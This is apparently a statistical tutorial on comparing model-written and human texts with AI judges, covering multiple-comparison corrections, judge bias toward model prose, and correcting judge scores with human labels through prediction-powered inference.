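Power here means the chance of showing that the best group differs from every other group. The overall family-wise error rate and the power are averages over samples of 15 to 1,000 items.

Holm's and Bonferroni's error rates are identical, which suggests that the simulation measured them only when no groups differed. In that case, both methods produce their first false positive at the same threshold. This would also explain the low rate for Benjamini-Hochberg, because the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate when every null hypothesis is true. The table therefore doesn't show how often these methods produce a false positive when some differences are real, which is the harder case for a method that loosens its threshold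 after each significant result.

Evalstats uses Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's procedure for fewer. Arawjo found Romano-Wolf unstable below about 20 items, with an error rate of 7.8% on real pass/fail data with ten items. Westfall-Young was better calibrated on small samples of rating scores, but Arawjo rejected it because its error rate exceeded 5% in some cases on pass/fail data and it ran much more slowly. The slower speed hardly matters for a single study, since it averaged about half a second on rating scores.

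These figures all come from comparing every pair of groups on one metric. The running example has one baseline and five correlated criteria, which Arawjo didn't simulate. Shaffer's procedure loses its advantage in that setting, which leaves Holm's method and a max-t procedure. Their power differs by only about one percentage point in the table. The gap could be wider with strongly correlated criteria, but an evaluator who wants a simple method gives up little by choosing Holm's.

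### Does an omnibus test protect the later ones?

An omnibus test checks several hypotheses at once. Hotelling's T-squared can do this for one variant across criteria. For several variants on one criterion, the usual choice is a repeated-measures analysis of variance, or ANOVA. It divides the variation in the scores into differences between sources, differences between prompts and a remainder, and then computes:

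F = [n × Σ(source average − overall average)² / (K − 1)] / (remaining variance)

K is the number of sources, which is five here because the human texts count as one. With two sources, F equals the square of the paired t-value. Removing the prompt differences matters as much as it does in a t-test. In Mandujano Reyes's study of six models, the p-value was 0.0005 when the test accounted for the questions and 0.013 when it did not. Like the pooled version of Dunnett's test, this ANOVA assumes that the variance of the difference between two sources is the same for every pair of sources.

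Mandujano Reyes recommends running the ANOVA first and corrected pairwise tests only if it is significant. That makes sense for a leaderboard, but less so for a comparison with human texts. In the running example, variants A, B and C differ from the human texts in clarity by +0.5, −0.2 and +0.1. If D also differs by +0.1, F is 2.6 and p is about 0.04, so the ANOVA across all five sources is significant. But no variant differs significantly from the human texts after Dunnett's correction. The ANOVA result comes largely from the gap between A and B, which is irrelevant to how either compares with the human texts.

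A variant can also differ significantly from the human texts when the ANOVA is not significant. Suppose A averages 0.58 above the human texts and the other three variants each average 0.29 above them. A's t-value is 2.59, which is significant under both Dunnett's and Bonferroni's corrections. The ANOVA gives p of about 0.16, because the three variants in the middle dilute the difference between A and the human texts. Dunnett's, Holm's and max-t methods control the error rate on their own, so requiring a significant ANOVA first can only lose real findings.

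Using a significant ANOVA to justify *uncorrected* tests (Fisher's least significant difference) is worse, and it fails in the same way as uncorrected tests after a significant T-squared. If A is much better than the human texts and B, C and D are equal to them, A will almost certainly make the ANOVA significant, and the chance of a false positive among the other three is then about 13%.

### Testing in a fixed order

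An evaluator can avoid dividing the 5% among the hypotheses if they have an order of importance. The evaluator writes down the order before seeing the scores, tests each hypothesis in turn at the full 5%, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. Testing continues past the first true null hypothesis on the list only if that hypothesis gives p below 0.05, so the chance of any false positive is at most 5%.

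For a single variant, a natural order is to test the composite score first and then the individual criteria. Suppose variant A averages half a point above the human texts on all five criteria, and the criteria correlate with each other at 0.8. The composite then has p = 0.025 and each criterion has p = 0.038. Testing in this fixed order makes all six results significant, because each p-value is below 0.05. Holm's method would find none significant, because the smallest p-value is above 0.05/6 = 0.0083.

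The drawback is that the sequence ends at the first non-significant result. If accuracy comes second and has p = 0.06, the evaluator can't claim a difference in clarity even if clarity has p = 0.0001. To avoid ranking the criteria, the evaluator could test the composite first and then apply Holm's method to all five criteria. In this example, that would leave only the composite significant. Starting with the composite is a poor choice if the variant may be better on some criteria and worse on others, because these effects can cancel out in the composite, and a non-significant composite ends the sequence before any criterion is tested.

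Four variants need four such sequences. The simplest safe approach is to test each sequence at 1.25%, a quarter of the 5%, but A's composite is then no longer significant. An evaluator who mainly cares about one variant, such as the one due for release, could instead use a single sequence that starts with that variant's composite.

### Which tests belong to one family?

The appropriate family of tests depends on what the evaluator would announce. If any significant result among the 20 could be reported as the main finding, the family is all 20 tests. If the team behind each variant reads and acts on only its own results, four families of five are defensible, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.0025. But each family then has its own 5% error rate, so the chance of at least one false positive across the study could reach about 19% if the four families were independent. The evaluator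 therefore shouldn't combine their results into a claim that "at least one model beats people at something".

Adding tests can make the existing ones easier to pass under the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, but never under Bonferroni's or Holm's. The p-value of 0.03 above was significant because the family also contained 0.004 and 0.015. If the other three p-values had been 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60, its threshold would have been 0.0125. An evaluator could therefore make a borderline result significant by adding comparisons that are bound to succeed, such as tests against deliberately damaged texts. This is a good reason to choose the family of tests before scoring.

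Published practice varies a lot. Astrin and colleagues compared their crisis-line model with three other models and applied Holm's method separately within each metric. They used seven metrics in two languages, so the 42 tests were split into families of three. The reported p-values were so small that correcting all 42 tests together would have led to the same conclusions.

*Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger family. The researchers altered models' internal activations to make them write more metaphors, idioms, irony or sarcasm, and an AI judge decided whether each text contained the intended figure of speech. The main analysis applied Benjamini-Hochberg to all 408 comparisons with unaltered output together. The figure of speech became significantly more common in 233 comparisons and significantly less common in six.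 A 5% false discovery rate allows for about 12 false positives among these 239 results, so all six decreases could be false. A second analysis, of 88 comparisons, used a separate family of 22 for each model.

Some papers leave the correction to the reader. Arata and Kurihara (2026), in *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report*, compared five speech systems in six languages on four metrics, stated that they had made no correction, and warned against reading much into borderline results. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a study of rewritten judge rubrics, labels its exploratory p-values as uncorrected. On two of its datasets, SummEval and HealthBench, 3 of 12 contrasts have p below 0.05. Only one, with p below 0.001, would remain significant after Holm's correction for those 12. Readers can apply the correction themselves because the table lists every contrast.

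In their comparison of AI judges with cheaper classifiers, Rao and Callison-Burch applied Holm's method within families of tests, such as the 27 comparisons for one classifier, but reported 34 more detailed tests without correction. Of these, 21 compared one classifier with an AI judge, and the classifier was significantly more accurate in seven and significantly less accurate in two. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 21 tests, so most of the nine differences are probably real, but we can't tell which from the uncorrected results.

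### The case against correcting

Some statisticians reject these corrections altogether. Their strongest argument is that variant A's clarity scores are the same whether or not the evaluator also tested variant D, so it seems odd for the evidence about A to depend on D. Corrections also penalise thorough studies and cause tests to miss more real differences. And they guard against the possibility that there are no true differences at all, which is hard to believe when the texts come from five different sources.

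This argument is persuasive if the evaluator reports all 20 differences with their intervals and nobody singles out the best. Each ordinary 95% interval then has about a 95% chance of containing the true difference. But readers and writers of press releases do single out the best, which changes what its p-value means. If there were no true differences and the 20 tests were independent, the smallest p-value would be below 0.034 in half of all studies. A clarity result of p = 0.038 would therefore be unremarkable as the best of those 20, but moderately good evidence if clarity had been the only planned test.

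Multiple comparisons remain a problem even if the 20 true differences are not all zero. In a small study, a true difference of 0.02 points can easily appear as 0.5, with a real chance of having the wrong sign. A sensible compromise is to publish all the uncorrected estimates and require a correction for any claim the evaluator chose after seeing them.

### Tests that never reach the paper

A correction covers only the tests that the evaluator counts. Suppose an evaluator tries three judges with two versions of the rubric and reports only the combination with the clearest result, so that the paper shows one of six tests. If the six results correlated at 0.8 because they came from the same texts, the false-positive rate would be about 14% instead of 5%.

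These choices can affect the results. The choice of judge alone decided whether Rao and Callison-Burch's two research agents differed significantly. The effect of a prompt also depends on the judge, according to the title of *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the text of a rubric criterion could predict a judge's verdicts better than chance without any information about the response. This is a correlation, and a shift that affects the scores of human and model texts equally would cancel in the difference scores. Still, it is a reason for evaluators to be wary of choosing the wording after seeing which version favours their model.

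The evaluator can choose the judge, its prompt and the rubric using pilot texts excluded from the final comparison, and record the choice. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* settles a related choice by using the judge's overall score for comparisons across tasks and the criterion scores only within each task. If the evaluator has already tried several combinations on the main data, the max-t procedure can include them all. For each writing prompt, the evaluator flips the signs of all the difference scores together, then takes the largest t-value across all combinations, variants and criteria.

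## Can a significant difference be an error of the judge?

A significant difference can be an error of the judge, and none of the tests described so far would reveal it. They assess whether a difference could plausibly have arisen by chance. If the judge scores model texts more generously than equally good human texts, the gap isn't due to chance, so a correction for multiple comparisons won't remove it.

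### Which judge errors cancel?

Take a text's true score to be the average score that careful human readers would give it. Suppose the judge adds an error c to every text and a further error b to model texts only. On each prompt:

judge's difference score = (A's true score + c + b) − (human text's true score + c) = true difference + b

The constant error c and any error that depends only on the prompt cancel in the difference scores, but the differential judge bias b remains in each one and therefore in their average.

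More data makes the false finding firmer. In this table, A and the human texts are truly equal, the judge has a bias of 0.2 in A's favour, and the difference scores have a standard deviation of 1.0:

| Prompts | Standard error | Average t-value | Chance of p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.224 | 0.9 | 14% |
| 200 | 0.071 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 8.9 | Over 99% |

Adding prompts shrinks the standard error but does not reduce the judge's bias. With 200 prompts, a typical 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.06 to 0.34, which excludes the true value of zero.

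Bias can also hide a real difference. If A is truly 0.6 points worse than the human texts and the judge adds 0.4 to A's scores, the average difference will be about −0.2. With 100 prompts, A would then usually pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of half a point.

An average difference of 0.2 looks the same whether A's texts are better by 0.2 or the judge is biased toward them by 0.2. No calculation on the judge's scores can separate these explanations. The evaluator needs outside information, usually human scores for some of the texts.

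### Do judges favour model-written text?

In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had language models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first. Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what.

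| Item | Model that wrote the text | AI judges choosing the model's text | People choosing the model's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The comparison with people matters because a preference for model text isn't a bias if the model text is better. The gap between AI judges and people is very large for products and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Only six people judged each type of item, and Laurito and colleagues call their human baseline preliminary. The AI judges date from 2024 or earlier and chose between texts instead of scoring them, so these percentages can't predict the bias of a current judge with a rubric.

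The study of short stories by Tutone and colleagues is closer to the running example, because people and an AI judge scored the same stories on the same 11 criteria. People found a significant difference on only two criteria, authenticity and elaboration, both in favour of the model stories. The AI judge found one on all 11. These are the model stories' average advantages on five of the criteria:

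| Criterion | Scored by people | Scored by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +0.15 | +0.70 |
| Fluency | +0.19 | +0.57 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | +0.13 |
| Creativity | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Elaboration | +0.37 | +0.14 |

The judge gave the model stories a larger advantage than people did on nine of the 11 criteria, and on novelty the difference was more than half a point on a five-point scale. But the count of significant results exaggerates the bias. On creativity, the two advantages are practically equal, yet p = 0.004 for the judge and p = 0.569 for people. The judge gave nearly every story a 5, so its scores hardly varied and even a small gap was significant. On elaboration, the judge gave the human stories an average of 4.86, which left little room for the model stories to score higher. To measure differential bias, an evaluator should compare the sizes of the gaps rather than count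 the significant ones.

### Own outputs, labels and formatting

In the study by Tutone and colleagues, the model-written stories came from five companies' models, and the judge gave all of them full marks on several criteria. The researchers describe the judge as favouring its own kind of text, but a general preference for model-written prose fits these results better than a preference for its own output.

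Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reached a similar conclusion by reanalysing the data of Laurito and colleagues, in which the same five models served as writers and judges. The analysis first accounts for how often all judges chose each writer's texts and how often each judge chose model texts in general. It then estimates how much more often a judge chose its own model's text. The answer was 1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.8 to 4.6. A true effect of five points would have had a 97% chance of showing up. (Żatuchin discloses running a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which has an interest in the question.)

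Other studies have found judges that favour their own outputs. Żatuchin's literature review lists *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) among those in which the effect varied between models and was strongest for a few frontier judges. The review also covers a study by Yang, Hu and colleagues that tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good texts. Eight judges favoured their own output and nine disfavoured it. Choosing a judge from a different company than the variants is a simple precaution, but it won't help if judges from different companies all favour model prose.

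A judge may favor model-written text because it is familiar. Żatuchin reports that Wataoka and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Since models tend to write text that other models can predict, this preference alone would bias the comparison against human writers.

Labels can also shift scores. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), Claude scored a text about chess 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model as its author, while Gemini scored a text about economics 0.28 lower under a rival's label. The direction seems to depend on both the judge and the text, so an evaluator can't correct for labels with a fixed adjustment. Removing the labels is easy, but the style remains. Tutone and colleagues gave their judge no labels.

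Formatting is part of that style. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five AI judges and two people chose between the responses in 30 pairs, which differed in their use of markdown, such as headings and bullet points. Four of the judges chose the markdown version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. One of the two people was the paper's first author, so the exact figures are unreliable. But if the variants use markdown and the human writers don't, a preference for markdown would shift every difference score in the same direction.

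### Does a detailed rubric prevent these biases?

The best evidence that a significant difference can be an error of the judge comes from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026). GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, and the same six configurations graded all the answers. On average, the Luna judges gave Luna's answers 0.874 of full marks and Sonnet's 0.886, while the Sonnet judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. Neither model's judges favoured its answers more than the other model's judges did.

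Longer answers to the same question scored higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the judge. Lin argues that this reflects completeness, because Sonnet's answers were about 2.3 times as long as Luna's but earned almost the same average, 0.868 against 0.875. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the averages could also be nearly equal if Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and the judges rewarded their length.

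Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions and found that nearly all of its effect came from the official answer. The judges were as reliable as before when they had the official answer but not the criteria and score levels. Removing the official answer too lowered reliability from 0.888 to 0.628 (on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable) and raised scores by 0.074 of full marks.

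The running example has criteria but no official answers. In Lin's study, the six writers' essays all scored within 0.04 of one another whatever guidance the judges had, so the study provides little evidence about prose. It also included no human-written answers or human markers. Tutone and colleagues gave their judge 11 named criteria, and it still favoured the model-written stories.

Some evidence from tasks closer to writing favours the rubric. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found, in Żatuchin's summary, that preference for a judge's own selections vanished on three of four rubric criteria after controls for quality and the judge's severity. However, that result concerns a judge's own output, and the comparison with human writers depends more on judges' shared preference for model prose.

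### When the verdict depends on the judge

The two research agents that Rao and Callison-Burch compared in *Autorubric* differed significantly under one judge and not under the other. Their scores, which are the weighted share of criteria that each agent's reports met on the 65 questions, show what lay behind the two p-values:

| Judge | OpenAI's agent | Google's agent | Gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
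| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.620 | 0.692 | 0.072 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.771 | 0.810 | 0.039 | 0.219 |

The benchmark's original evaluation used the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the judge, which ranked the agents in the opposite order, with scores of 0.703 and 0.693. A bias toward the judge's own model family doesn't explain the pattern, since Google's judge gave Google's agent the smaller advantage.

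One significant and one non-significant result don't establish that the two judges in the table disagree about the agents. The gaps have standard errors of about 0.023 and 0.031, calculated from the p-values, so the difference of 0.033 between them could well be chance. To test for disagreement directly, the evaluator can run a paired t-test on the two judges' difference scores for the 65 questions.

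Rao and Callison-Burch found that the judges agreed more on which questions were hard than on which agent was best. The judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of individual criteria, and disagreed about twice as often on criteria requiring critical analysis as on those requiring lists or depth.

Judges that agree may still share a bias. On the five benchmarks that Ba and colleagues used, the majority vote of panels of 5 to 17 judges was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. Their method flags the riskiest verdicts without human labels, which can help decide what people should review, but it doesn't estimate the average bias in a comparison.

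### Correcting the difference with human scores

Prediction-powered inference combines many cheap machine scores with a few human ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Arawjo's evalstats package applies it to nine common tests, including the paired t-test. For a paired comparison on one criterion, it works like this:

1. The judge scores both texts on all n prompts, which gives n difference scores dᵢ.
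2. The evaluator draws L of the prompts at random, and people score both texts on each of them. This gives L human difference scores yᵢ.
3. On those L prompts, the evaluator calculates the average of yᵢ − dᵢ, which estimates how far the judge is off and in which direction.
4. The evaluator adds this average to the judge's average difference over all n prompts.

The full formula multiplies the judge's scores by a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1:

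corrected difference = λ × (average of dᵢ over all n prompts) + average of (yᵢ − λdᵢ) over the L labelled prompts

With λ = 1 this is the four-step procedure, and with λ = 0 it is the human average. A constant judge bias b contributes +λb to the first term and −λb to the second, so it cancels on average for any λ.

The weight affects only the precision. The best choice is the slope of a regression of the human difference scores on the judge's, or ρ × (standard deviation of y)/(standard deviation of d), where ρ is the correlation between them. The standard error is then:

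SE² = (variance of y / L) × [1 − ρ²(1 − L/n)]

The bracket shows how much the judge helps. Dividing L by it gives the effective sample size, the number of human-labelled prompts that would be equally precise without a judge. For 30 labelled prompts out of 300 and a squared correlation of 0.4:

effective sample size = 30 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.9) = 30 / 0.64 ≈ 47

Suppose the running example is expanded to 300 prompts, and the judge puts variant A 0.20 ahead. On the 30 labelled prompts, the average judge difference is 0.25 and the average human difference is 0.05. The judge and human differences both have a standard deviation of 1.0, so the best weight is √0.4 ≈ 0.63.

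| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 300 prompts | 0.20 | 0.058 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| People alone, 30 prompts | 0.05 | 0.183 | −0.32 to 0.42 |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 0.00 | 0.159 | −0.33 to 0.33 |
| Corrected, λ = 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.146 | −0.28 to 0.32 |

The judge's scores alone would have given a significant result (p < 0.001). The corrected estimate is slightly below the human one because the judge's scores suggest that A happened to do better on the 30 labelled prompts than on the rest.

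Arawjo warns against measuring the bias, subtracting it and then using the judge's own standard error. In this example, the interval would run from −0.11 to 0.11, as if the evaluator knew the bias exactly. But the evaluator estimates the bias from 30 prompts, and most of the uncertainty comes from that estimate. Scoring more texts with the judge would help little, because even with unlimited prompts the effective sample size would only rise from 47 to 50.

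The correlation in the formula is between difference scores, which can be much lower than the correlation between scores of single texts. In the running example, half of the variance in scores comes from the prompts. Suppose the judge and the human raters agree perfectly about that half, and their scores for single texts correlate at 0.66. Subtraction removes that half, so their difference scores correlate at only 0.32. The square of 0.32 is 0.10, so 30 labels are equivalent to 33 instead of 47.

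### A false finding with "substantial agreement"

Arawjo tested the correction on 860 essays by American students learning English. The essays covered four topics, and trained raters had scored them on a five-point scale. The average human score for each topic was between 3.06 and 3.15, and the differences between topics weren't significant (p = 0.47).

Six AI judges from different providers then scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the judges' agreement with the human raters had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.66 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), which researchers conventionally call "substantial". But a test on the judges' scores gave p = 0.00019 for a difference between topics, and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly after Holm's correction. With prediction-powered inference, p was 0.31.

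The judges scored essays about being busy 0.15 too high relative to the raters, and essays about distance learning 0.06 too low. This happened even though the analysis used several judges, example essays from other topics and random samples, and all these safeguards worked as intended.

Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of essays for human scoring. The corrected overall test was significant in 5.0% of them, the rate expected when there is no difference. Arawjo had picked these four topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the case shows that such errors happen but not how often. People wrote all the essays, and the four groups contained different essays, so the bias was between topics, not between human and model writers.

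The correction can also recover a difference that the judge's scores miss. In a second example, with simulated scores, Arawjo gave a plain-writing prompt a true advantage of 1.5 points out of 25, but made the judge favour longer texts, and the plain texts were shorter. The judge's scores showed a difference of −0.08. After correction with 15 labelled items per condition, the estimate was +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. This sample of labelled items was somewhat lucky, since only about 63% of random samples led to the right conclusion.

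### Why high agreement offers no protection

Agreement statistics mostly measure whether the judge and the raters put the same texts at the top and bottom, so they change little when the judge's scores for one group of texts shift slightly. Suppose the raters' scores and the judge's scores both have a standard deviation of 1, and their quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.90. Adding 0.2 to the judge's scores for model texts, which make up half of the sample, lowers kappa to 0.89. The same bias produces a significant difference between model and human texts in 80% of studies with 200 prompts.

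High agreement can make a false positive more likely. A judge with less random error agrees better with people, but its standard error is also smaller, so the same bias is more likely to produce a significant difference. With a bias of 0.2 and 200 prompts, the average t-value rises from 1.9 to 2.8 to 4.0 as the standard deviation of the difference scores falls from 1.5 to 1.0 to 0.7. In Arawjo's simulations of five-point scores, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, and it returned to 5% only above 0.99, where almost no bias was possible. On pass/fail scores, higher agreement did lower the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% with a kappa of 0.81. These rates depend on the biases that Arawjo chose to simulate, so they can't be used to estimate the risk in a particular study.

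### Is correction always necessary?

Arawjo calls correction mandatory, however good the agreement looks. Failing to detect bias in a small labelled sample is no reason to skip the correction, because the test has little power. In the 300-prompt example, the judge's errors have a standard deviation of about 0.86, so a test on 30 labelled prompts has less than a one in four chance of detecting a bias of 0.2. Raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 150 labelled prompts.

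But the correction has its own requirements, and they are expensive:

- **Random labelling.** The evaluator has to draw the prompts at random, and people have to score the human text and every variant's text on each one. Labelling the texts that look most doubtful, such as those flagged by the method of Ba and colleagues, would give a misleading estimate of the average error. So would adjusting the judge's prompt on the same texts, because the judge would then look more accurate than it is.
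- **Enough labels.** Arawjo recommends at least 30 per condition, and the 15-item minimum in evalstats also applies to labels. With four variants and a human baseline, 30 prompts means 150 texts, or 300 readings if two people score each text.
- **Trustworthy raters.** The method treats the human scores as correct on average. Careless but even-handed raters only widen the interval. If they consistently mark down anything that reads like AI, the corrected result will include their bias in place of the judge's.
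- **Blinding.** Raters shouldn't know who wrote each text. They may guess from the style, so it's worth asking them to guess afterwards and checking whether the difference depends on their guesses.

The judge's scores must also track the human scores closely enough to justify using them. Arawjo's rule of thumb is a squared correlation of at least 0.4, at which the human scores give as much precision as roughly one and a half times as many would without the judge. Below 0.2, the evaluator should discard the judge's scores and analyse only the human ones. In the essay case, the 30 human scores per topic would have led to a false finding in 3.7% of random samples on their own, the same rate as the corrected analysis. The protection against false findings therefore came from the human scores, while the judge's scores added precision.

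The correction makes little sense for the running example. It requires at least 50 judged items in Evalstats, and the study has only 20 prompts. People could score all 100 texts in less time than it would take to label 30 prompts of a larger study, which would leave no judge bias to correct.

Arawjo's rule has one stated exception, for studies of the judges themselves. An evaluator without human labels can also honestly report an uncorrected result as a statement about the judge, such as "Claude scored A's texts higher for clarity". It helps to add how much bias would overturn a claim about quality. Variant A's clarity difference has an interval of 0.03 to 0.97, so a bias of 0.03 would remove significance and a bias of 0.5 would explain the entire difference. The judge in Tutone and colleagues' study gave model stories an excess of about 0.5 for novelty, on a scale half as long. A gap of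 three points would be hard to attribute to bias alone.

### Other ways of using human labels

Several other methods compare AI judges with people, but most are meant for a different question. The method of Lee and colleagues (2026) is the closest to prediction-powered inference. According to Arawjo, it gives confidence intervals for pass rates in large samples and doesn't extend to hypothesis tests on other kinds of scores. It could suit a pass/fail criterion on a large benchmark, but not rubric scores on a few hundred prompts.

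Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, present Bridge, a model of why judges and people differ. It assumes that each text has an unobserved quality Z in human eyes, and that the judge responds to a distorted version of it:

judge's view of the text = β × Z + γ₁ × (feature 1) + γ₂ × (feature 2) + …

The features can be length, number of paragraphs, use of markdown or anything else the evaluator can measure. Cutpoints turn the human's and the judge's positions on the continuous scale into scores, as in the ordinal models that critics of averaging recommend. To fit the model, the evaluator obtains the judge's probability of giving each score, converts these probabilities into a position on the scale, and uses that position and the features to predict the human ratings. Each γ has a p-value, and a positive γ for length means that the judge rewards length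 more than people do.

An evaluator could include "written by a model" as a feature, and its γ would then measure differential judge bias on Bridge's internal scale. Bridge can therefore show where a bias comes from, but it assumes that the features are the right ones and that their effects are linear, and its p-values are large-sample approximations. Prediction-powered inference can't identify the cause of a bias, but it works even when the cause is unknown. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that people also have preferences about length and style, so removing a judge's preference altogether could move its scores further from human ones.

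*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test of whether an AI judge may replace a human annotator. At least three people score the same 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and counts how often the judge's score is at least as close to the remaining people's scores as the omitted person's score is. A t-test then checks whether the judge wins often enough, with an allowance for its lower cost, and a correction accounts for running one test per person. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

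A judge can pass this test with a bias large enough to invalidate a comparison. Suppose each person's scores vary randomly around the consensus with a standard deviation of 1, while the judge is always exactly 0.2 too high on model texts. The judge will be closer to the consensus than a given person on about 84% of those texts, so it will pass easily. But averaging over 200 prompts shrinks a person's random error and leaves the judge's bias at 0.2. Calderon and colleagues use their test to decide whether a judge can replace annotators, and they refer readers to other methods, including prediction-powered inference, for correcting a biased estimate.

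| Method | What it tells the evaluator | Does it correct a paired difference in rubric scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference, in Arawjo's evalstats | How large the difference is after allowing for judge error | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | An interval for a pass rate | No |
| Bridge, by Maia Polo and colleagues | Which features of a text make the judge differ from people | Only indirectly, through adjusted scores |
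| Alternative annotator test, by Calderon and colleagues | Whether the judge is as good as a typical annotator | No |

### Correcting several criteria at once

None of these methods tests several criteria jointly. Evalstats corrects one score at a time, and Arawjo lists analysis of several metrics as future work. Bridge models a single rating per text, and the alternative annotator test compares one set of annotations.

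In principle, the formula for the corrected difference also works for a difference vector, with a matrix of weights in place of λ. The evaluator could then compute a version of Hotelling's T-squared from the corrected averages and their covariance matrix. But with five criteria and 30 labelled prompts, the covariance matrix would depend on very few human scores, and the F-distribution would no longer give exact p-values. The test isn't a safe choice until someone has checked in simulations how often it gives false positives.

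Two simpler approaches need no new theory. The evaluator can compute composites from the judge's and the human raters' criterion scores, using the same weights, and correct the difference between composites as a single number. Or the evaluator can correct each criterion separately and apply Holm's method to the corrected p-values. The second approach is better for finding which criteria differ, since the judge's bias may vary between them. In the stories studied by Tutone and colleagues, the judge overstated the models' advantage in novelty and understated it in elaboration, and a composite would have partly cancelled these errors.
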